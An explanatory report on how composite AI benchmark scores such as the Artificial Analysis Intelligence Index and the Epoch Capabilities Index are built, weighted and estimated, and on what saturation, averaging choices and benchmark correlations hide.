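# Composite AI benchmark scores: what they hide and how models are tuned to them

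## What benchmark composites are and who relies on them

A benchmark composite is a single score that sums up how an AI model performed on many tests. Evaluators calculate composites mostly for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two composites that often come up in public discussion of AI progress are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Companies consult these scores before buying AI products, reporters use them to rank new models, and people who debate AI policy use them to judge which country is ahead.

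### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI models. A benchmark included in a composite is called a component. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for example, is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing earns about 25%.

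Most newer benchmarks ask for more than a multiple-choice answer, and scoring them is more complicated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes several methods. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model works at a computer's command line on 66 tasks, and automatic tests determine whether each result passes. On GDP.pdf, it answers questions about long professional documents, and a second language model grades each answer against a list of criteria. A model that misses one criterion gets no credit for the task. For part of AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, language models judge which of two submissions is better, and Artificial Analysis converts these judgments into an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. Because a model's output varies from run to run, Artificial Analysis repeats some tests three or five times and averages the results.

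Small differences in score can come down to a few tasks. When Artificial Analysis added Terminal-Bench 4.0 to its index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. On 66 tasks, that lead amounts to fewer than five tasks.

As models improve, they also saturate benchmarks, which means the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Lee (2026) traces this for MMLU in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3, the best language model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and since 2024 every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can hardly go higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

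In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly how much the gap could vary by chance. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio. The index equals 1 when the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as they move apart. They call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, meaning the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached that threshold.

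Many tests have stopped separating the leading models, but the estimate that nearly half have is less certain. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. The index is about 0.78 if the test counts as 100 questions, but practically zero if all 10,000 count. When they varied this setting, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated changed little, but most benchmarks moved into a different band. The index also rises when models have similar scores well below 100%, even though a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

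### Why evaluators combine tests

Test designers respond to saturation by writing harder tests. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-authored Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4% on it. By July 2026 the leading models scored above 50%. But each replacement interrupts the record of progress. The scores alone don't show how much harder Humanity's Last Exam is than MMLU, so comparing a 90% on MMLU with a 13% on the new exam doesn't measure how far models have come.

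*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes the same problem. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they score in its middle range, and models now pass through that range quickly. The first GPT and its successor GPT-2, for example, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Each benchmark also covers only a narrow part of what models can do. And two models can be compared on a benchmark only if somebody has run both on it, which often nobody has. The paper's dataset holds 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

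Combining tests helps with all of this, though the two composites do it differently and for different purposes.

The AA Index compares currently available models. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Component | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects from large collections of files |
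| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office workflows across simulated business applications |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks at a command line |
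| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve difficult physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer hard academic questions, from a set based on Humanity's Last Exam |

The tests consist mainly of English text, and some include images for models that accept them. Artificial Analysis measures other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately from the index.

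The company changes the components as models master them, so that the top models' scores remain distinguishable. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the company rebuilt the index in January 2026 so that top models scored 50 or below. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because it had saturated. A score on the AA Index therefore means little without the version number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The same model scored 51 on version 4.3 a few months later because the test was harder.

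Epoch AI uses the ECI to compare models across years. It estimates the relative difficulty of 41 benchmarks from the results of models that have taken more than one of them. It then places models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model scores higher by doing better on harder benchmarks. An old model and a new one can therefore appear on the same chart even if they have no benchmarks in common. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

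The scale has no natural zero and no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's "time horizon" when the ECI launched, though that relationship may have changed since. The time horizon, which the AI evaluation group METR estimates for each model, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate.

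Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully captures what a model can do. They used one because it was the simplest assumption that might work, and found that the resulting ranking broadly matched people's experience of the models. Artificial Analysis has since added a similar scale, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. It appears beside the main index in its *AI Trends*.

In November 2026, one model led both composites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 174 on the ECI, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that it scored 65 on the AA Index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two scores use unrelated scales, and neither is a percentage.

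Small leads deserve some caution. Epoch AI now publishes the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

### Who uses the scores

Artificial Analysis addresses buyers most directly, and it publishes prices next to scores for them. On version 4.3 of its index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. The company also publishes separate indices for fields such as law, finance and health care. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 led the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by 12 points in the strategy and operations index and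 cost more than a hundred times as much per task. Whether that lead is worth the extra cost depends on the buyer's work, so it can't be determined from the index alone.

Journalists use composites to rank newly released models, and the choice of composite can change which model they report as the leader. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, it ranked first on the AA Index with 61 points, one ahead of Claude Fable 5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first, and Opus 5 scored two points below Fable 5. The Decoder reported both results and concluded, reasonably, that the leaders were too close for any of them to have a clear advantage.

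Analysts care more about gaps and trends than about which model currently ranks first. Epoch AI used the ECI to find that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. Others use composites to estimate how far Chinese developers trail American ones, or how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, cites the ECI as evidence that China is well behind in general capability and asks why so many people in Washington believe otherwise. Her essay is part of a debate over whether the United States can risk slowing down, so an error in the index would affect more than model rankings.

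Some people also want to use such a scale for early warning that AI systems are speeding up AI research, since capability scores should then start to climb faster. In simulated data, Epoch AI could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That is encouraging, but simulated data fit the method's assumptions better than real releases do.

The AI laboratories whose models are scored also use composites themselves. Anthropic tracks its own progress with the AECI, an internal version of the ECI that adds many unpublished benchmarks. PYMNTS describes the AA Index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite, and Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 5 before its release. Google DeepMind funded the research paper behind the ECI, and two of its staff co-wrote it, although Epoch AI runs the index independently. Some people now propose using an index of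 this kind to set the pace of frontier AI development.

### How developers build the models

What a composite measures depends partly on how developers train the models being tested. They start with pretraining, in which they show a neural network an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the network to better predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluency, but it does not by itself make the model good at completing tasks.

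Developers therefore add further training, called post-training, and reinforcement learning is a central part of it. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader scores each attempt, for example by running tests on a program or checking a calculation against a known answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, drew attention partly for doing this at low cost. Stanford HAI explains that its developers compared groups of attempts against preset rules, so they needed neither labeled data nor a separate critic model.

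According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains increasingly come from post-training and other techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Developers seem to have shifted their spending in the same direction. Qian quotes estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

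Most benchmarks, as Lee points out, consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. A developer who wants a higher score and one who wants a more useful model may therefore start with very similar exercises, and readers cannot tell from the composite alone which goal the developer had.

Composites have three main weaknesses. The best system in a field may get a modest total, or no score at all. The total also leaves out any skill that the component benchmarks don't test, however much that skill matters in practice. And a developer can train a model, or choose how to present and run it, so that it does better on the tests in the index than on equally difficult work elsewhere.

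## How separate scores become one number

The AA Index and the ECI both reduce a table of test results to one score per model. Artificial Analysis uses weights it sets in advance, and Epoch AI uses test difficulties it estimates from the results. Both methods involve choices that can change which model comes first.

### The weighted average

Artificial Analysis calculates the AA Index by putting each component's result on a scale from 0 to 100 and taking a weighted average. The table gives the weights in version 5.0.1. The last column is the weight divided by the number of tasks, which is how far the index rises if a model solves one more task in every run.

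| Component | Weight | Tasks or questions | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | depends on the Elo rating |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |
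| AA-Omniscience, avoiding made-up answers | 5% | 3,000 | depends on the other answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The weights apply to whole tests, so individual tasks count very unequally. One physics problem in CritPt counts as much as 25 questions in HLE-Diamond, or 75 in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience. A model that happens to suit two of the 40 physics problems gains half a point on the index. Artificial Analysis runs each problem five times, but the sample is still only 40 problems.

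AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined to answer every question would get no points for accuracy but the full 5 points for not hallucinating.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, and only the difference between two such ratings matters. On the standard scale, a model rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their comparisons. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, to 1000 and rates other models relative to it. The pass-or-fail checks in AA-Briefcase also feed into the rating, through simulated matches based on how many checks each model passed. The company then converts the rating with this formula:

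component score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The clamp turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1. A model rated 500 or lower therefore scores 0, and a model would need a rating of 2500 to score 1. GPT-5.5's rating of 1000 becomes 0.25, or 25 points out of 100, which adds 3.75 points to its index score at the component's 15% weight. Each further 200 Elo points add 10 points to the component score and 1.5 points to the index. To gain as much from FrontierCode, a model would have to solve about 13 more of its 132 tasks.

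The 2000 in the formula matters as much as the 15% weight. If Artificial Analysis had chosen 1000, the same 200-point lead would be worth 3 index points. Neither number is derived from the models' work, and the company says it may change the formula's parameters as models improve. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that published scores don't drift as new opponents arrive.

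A component's influence on the ranking depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight. Suppose the leading models all score between 94 and 96 on a component that counts for 15% of the index, and between 20 and 60 on one that counts for 5%. The gap between any two of these models can change the index by at most 0.3 points on the first component and 2 points on the second. As a component saturates, it keeps its official weight but has less effect on the ranking.

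### How strengths make up for weaknesses

In any average of this kind, a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, a property called compensation. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories of the AA Index. Its overall score, the average of the four, was 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same overall score, although Mistral Large 4 scored three times as high in its best category as in its worst. If its lowest score fell to zero, a rise from 40.6 to 53.6 in its best category would leave the overall score unchanged.

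Artificial Analysis is much less forgiving within some of its components. A model gets zero for a FrontierCode task if it fails any check marked as blocking. In AutomationBench-AA, it normally gets credit for the share of objectives it completed, but it gets zero if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that must stay true throughout the task. Filling in the rest of a form correctly therefore doesn't make up for damaging a customer record. But when the company combines the component scores, solving more physics problems can still offset poor office work.

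Other ways of averaging allow less compensation. Suppose model A scores 60 in all four categories, and model B scores 90, 90, 50 and 20. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average that the AA Index uses, puts B ahead:

- A: (60 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 60
- B: (90 + 90 + 50 + 20) / 4 = 62.5

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. A still gets 60, but B gets about 53 (the fourth root of 8,100,000), which reverses their ranking even though the individual scores are the same.

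Ten extra points in any category raise the arithmetic mean by 2.5. The geometric mean rises by the same amount for a given percentage improvement in any category, so an extra point raises it most in the model's weakest category. If B raised its lowest score from 20 to 40, its geometric mean would go from 53 to 63 and B would overtake A.

The geometric mean suits a buyer whose work needs all four skills together, since one weak step can ruin the whole job. It is a poor choice for very hard tests, because a single zero makes the entire score zero, and a model that goes from 1% to 2% in one of four categories, perhaps by luck, raises its total by 19%. Artificial Analysis avoids that problem by using the arithmetic mean, but this lets a high score in one category fully make up for a low score in another. Mistral Large 4's geometric mean would be about 23.7, which would put it behind the model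 with 26 in every category.

### What happens when the components change

The AA Index went from version 4.0 to version 5.0 within 2026, and the changes make its scores hard to compare even over a few months. Claude Opus 5 led with a score of 61 in July, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3. Plotting these scores together would make AI appear to be getting worse, but Opus 5 itself scores only 51 on version 4.3.

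Replacing a component test can change both the scores and the ranking. Suppose two leading models both score 95 on a saturated test with a weight of 10%. The test adds 9.5 points to each total, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. The evaluator then replaces it with a harder test, on which the first model scores 40 and the second scores 30. Their totals fall by 5.5 and 6.5 points, and the first model's lead grows by one point.

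When an index replaces one test with another at the same weight, the gap between two models changes by that weight times the difference between their gap on the new test and their gap on the old one. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lead of 7.1 points over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 contributes 0.7 points to the gap between their index scores at a weight of 10%. In July 2026, the first and second models on the index were one point apart, so replacing one or two components could easily have changed their order. Neither order would have been a mistake, because the two versions of the index measure different mixtures of skills.

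The index can also change when the list of tests stays the same. For version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis changed only the statistical method behind the Elo ratings, to account for some judgments being more reliable than others. The company reports that the ratings shifted but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Because the clamp formula uses the ratings themselves, a shift changes how much AA-Briefcase adds to each model's total even if the order stays the same. For CritPt, the index uses a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems, and a different selection would give different scores.

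An old model can appear in a new version only if Artificial Analysis runs it on the new components. This is expensive when there are many models, and impossible when a developer has withdrawn one. The ECI instead keeps old tests, including MMLU, in the calculation.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The ECI is based on item response theory, a set of statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It is a latent-trait model, meaning that it infers an ability nobody can observe directly from scores that they can. Ho and colleagues begin with a simple assumption. A benchmark that is far too hard for a model gives a score near 0%, and one that is far too easy gives a score near 100%. In between, the score rises roughly in line with the model's capability. If the transitions are smooth, the result is an S-shaped curve,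 and they use the standard logistic one:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is therefore good at separating models of similar capability, but Epoch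 AI notes that it will probably saturate quickly.

The same level of capability can produce very different scores, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which uses values from before the latest revision, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on mock problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. An average of such scores would depend heavily on which tests were run. The latent-trait method uses both scores to estimate a single capability number.

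To get from a score back to a capability, the formula can be turned around. If p is the score, then p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

This is how the ECI can compare models that have no tests in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model took only the easy test and scored 50%. A newer model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. The newest model took only the hard test and scored 50%.

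1. The old model's capability equals the difficulty of the easy test, because it scored 50%.
2. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test. The natural logarithm of 0.88 / 0.12 is about 2, and dividing by the slope gives 20, so this model is 20 points above the old one.
3. The same model scored 12% on the hard test, which puts it 20 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 40 points harder than the easy one.
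4. The newest model scored 50% on the hard test, so it is 40 points above the old model.

The estimates in this example all depend on the middle model. If its 12% was too low because someone ran it with poor software, the hard test would look harder than it is and the newest model more capable than it is. This can happen in practice because Epoch AI runs only some of the tests itself, in a consistent way. It collects other results from elsewhere, and Ho and colleagues say these generally come from different setups for different models. Many overlapping results make the estimates less dependent on any one of them.

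In a real calculation, the slopes and difficulties are also unknown at the start. Ho and colleagues had to estimate a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, from about five scores for each unknown. They started with a guess for every value. A computer then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared differences between the expected and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. This takes a few seconds.

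The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores the same, since only C − D appears in the formula. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes also leaves them the same. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale and 150 on the published ECI, much as one temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

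### Why a model needs four results, and why its score can move

A model's result on one benchmark depends on its general capability, how well it happens to suit that test, and chance. One or two results are not enough to separate these factors. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with three or fewer results, which also increased the overlap between benchmarks. They tried other thresholds and got very similar findings. The first published version of the ECI also left out models from before 2023 because, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, they had so few results that their estimates could have been misleading.

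Four results don't help much if they are all close to 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, the step from 50% to 51% corresponds to half an ECI point, but the step from 98% to 99% corresponds to almost nine. One lucky answer near the top can therefore suggest a big difference in capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI, in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The exact figures depend on the simplifications, but any S-shaped curve has this problem because it flattens at the top. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after normalization, but it then counts all the model's scores, including those outside that range.

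Unlike the AA Index, the ECI has no fixed list of weights. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks, which are mostly steep ones on which the model scores near the middle. One extra ECI point should raise a model's ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points if it scores around 50%, but by only 1 point if it scores around 95%. A benchmark's weight can therefore vary greatly from model to model.

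This method also lets strong results compensate for weak ones. If a model does better than expected on one benchmark and worse on another, the method places it somewhere in between. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. The next section discusses whether one number fits the results well enough to justify this.

A model's ECI can also change without the model being retested. Epoch AI calculates all the values together, so new results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the score of every other model tested on that benchmark. In the example above, if several more models took both tests and their results reduced the estimated difficulty gap from 40 points to 35, the newest model's ECI would fall by 5 points.

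New benchmarks are especially likely to cause such changes. When a very hard test comes out, most models score close to zero on it, so the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these tests. If so, the few models that do well on them are rated too highly at first, and their ratings may fall when later models' results show that the tests were easier than estimated.

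Epoch AI's formula for the ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so the index excludes tests that produce Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, in which models compete at building web pages. Artificial Analysis can include an Elo rating because it chooses how to convert it. Epoch AI avoids that choice but loses the information in those tests.

### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it estimates these numbers but kept the same formula for the expected score. The earlier method found the single set of values that best fitted the results. The new Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, with a probability attached. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

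The calculation starts with assumptions about which values are plausible, made before using any benchmark results. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI allows a very wide range and doesn't consider a model's developer, release date or computing power. The software then draws at least 4,000 complete sets of values, and sets that explain the benchmark results well come up more often. A model's published ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the draws.

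To compare two models, one can count the draws in which each has the higher capability. The 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, for example, means that GPT-6 Astra has the higher capability in about 72 of every 100 draws. This is better than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap, because the same error can affect both scores. If both models took the same hard test and Epoch AI has underestimated its difficulty, both scores are too low, but the difference between them may still be about right.

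Epoch AI rescales every draw to keep its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at their fixed values, so their scores have no uncertainty. Any other model's interval describes the uncertainty in its score relative to those two.

The revision also lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. Epoch AI assumes that a model's actual score varies around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s differs by benchmark. If s is 0.10, a typical deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A surprising result on a noisy benchmark moves a model's ECI less than the same result on a reliable one.

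Epoch AI models this variation with a beta distribution, which suits scores because it covers only values between 0 and 1. But it can't handle a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips the scores, raising any below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering any above 0.999 to 0.999. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on how scores are clipped.

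The closer to 1 Epoch AI sets the limit, the more strongly a perfect score raises the model's estimated capability, because a score enters the beta distribution partly through the logarithm of one minus the score. That logarithm is about −4.6 for a score of 0.99, −6.9 for 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999, and it falls toward minus infinity as the score approaches 1. With ARC-AGI's slope, the basic formula would place a model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty for a score of 0.99, 33 points above for 0.999 and 44 points above for 0.9999. The full method reduces this effect by weighing the perfect score against the model's other results.

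The data aren't enough to determine which limit is right. On a test with 66 tasks, a model that succeeds 97% of the time would still get a perfect score in about 13% of attempts, if the tasks are independent. A perfect score on such a test is therefore consistent with a true success rate of either 97% or 99.99%. This problem is likely to grow as more models get perfect scores on older benchmarks. Requiring four mid-range scores doesn't remove it, because models that qualify keep their perfect scores too.

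### What the distance between two scores means

The ECI has no natural zero, so ratios between scores aren't meaningful. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend indicates faster progress.

Within the formula, equal distances on the ECI scale correspond to equal proportional changes in the odds of success on a given benchmark. A gain of 10 points multiplies those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts.

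It is much less clear that equal distances mean equal gains in capability, because those distances depend on the choice of curve. Suppose three models score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, the step from 80% to 95% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 80% (1.56 versus 1.39). If the score rose with capability in a straight line up to 100%, the second step would be half as large as the first. Both curves put the models in the same order, but progress speeds up a little on the logistic curve and slows down sharply on the straight line.

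Results on other benchmarks seem to offer a way to choose between the logistic curve and the straight line. Suppose the same three models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a harder test. Both methods make the two steps between the models equal on this test. That nearly matches the logistic curve's result on the first test but contradicts the straight line's, which looks like good evidence for the logistic curve.

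But the comparison works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched sideways. We have little reason to expect this of tests as different as multiple-choice questions and week-long business projects. If each benchmark's curve could rise in its own way, one could stretch any part of the capability scale, adjust the curves to match, and fit the scores equally well. The results would still show which models are more capable, but not by how much. This is the strongest reason to doubt the distances the ECI reports between models, and collecting more scores of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

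IQ tests, to which Epoch AI compares its index, have a similar limitation. Psychologists traditionally convert people's ranks into points on a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention. The scores don't establish that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence, though they can still help predict how people will do at school or work.

Trends are also hard to interpret because the tests change along with the models, as people write new benchmarks to distinguish the latest ones. If developers concentrate on coding while test designers add many hard coding benchmarks, the ECI shifts toward the skill that is improving fastest. It may then rise faster even if the rate of progress across a fixed set of skills has not changed. Unlike the AA Index, the ECI has no break between versions where a reader would notice that the mix has changed.

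These objections matter more for some uses than for others. A large lead will probably hold under any reasonable choice of curve, and so will the finding that models have improved enormously since 2023. But claims that progress has become 20% faster, or that one release was a bigger step than another, depend on the distances between scores. They are more convincing if they still hold when analysts try a different curve or use only benchmarks that predate the models in question.

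Even if we take the ECI's distances at face value, progress can look quite different on other measures. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. The formula implies that the same yearly rise multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6.

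## What a single number captures and what it averages away

A composite score makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. If skill in mathematics were unrelated to skill in coding, an average of the two would describe neither. Benchmark scores are fairly well correlated, partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Two models with the same composite score can still differ a lot on individual tests.

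### How well benchmarks agree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks in pairs using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median across pairs is 0.73. Tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, typically agree only slightly more closely (median 0.79) than tests in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test (median 0.68).

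The ECI's correlations with these benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Epoch AI calculates the ECI from the same benchmarks.

A stricter check is to hide one benchmark and try to predict its scores from the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with results that Artificial Analysis had published by July 6, 2026. The data covered 96 model configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps, and Zhu predicted the scores on each of these from the other 11.

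| What the prediction used | Variation in the hidden scores it explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale only | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three separate factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

A plain average therefore predicts most of the differences between models on a test it doesn't include, and predicts them much better than the release date does. Zhu found that splitting the average into three factors made predictions slightly better with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

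Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar result with more varied data. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. From a model's results on just five benchmarks, they could predict its other published scores with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. That is accurate enough to decide whether a model is worth testing further, but not to rank the leading models, whose scores often differ by less.

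### Why release dates inflate the agreement

Models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlation between tests that have little else in common. Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 take two tests, and every newer model beats every older one on both. Among models from the same year, rankings on the two tests are unrelated. The rank correlation across all six models will still average about 0.77. Even if the tests rank each year's models in opposite orders, the correlation is 0.54.

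The example is extreme, but it shows that a median of 0.73 is compatible with much weaker agreement among models released at the same time. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures. Its results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, so they correlate strongly with other benchmarks that cover many years. Its results for Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, cover only models released since December 2024, so the rankings can differ more from those on other benchmarks. Some of the correlations also come from as few as five shared models, where swapping two neighbors in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

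People use composite scores to compare models across years and within a single generation. The broad trend helps an analyst who wants to know whether AI has improved since 2023, because nearly every test shows it. A buyer choosing between two models released this autumn needs to know how well tests agree within one generation, and correlations across all years overstate that agreement.

### The general factor and "Claudiness"

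A correlation describes only two benchmarks at a time, so researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to describe many at once. On a chart with mathematics scores on one axis and coding scores on the other, each model is a point. Because the scores rise together, the points form a long, narrow cloud along the diagonal. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, which is called the first component. A model's position along that direction is a weighted sum of its two scores and serves as a measure of overall strength. The second component is at right angles to the first, and here it measures whether a model leans toward mathematics or coding. The procedure is the same with 30 benchmarks and 30 axes, and each new component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

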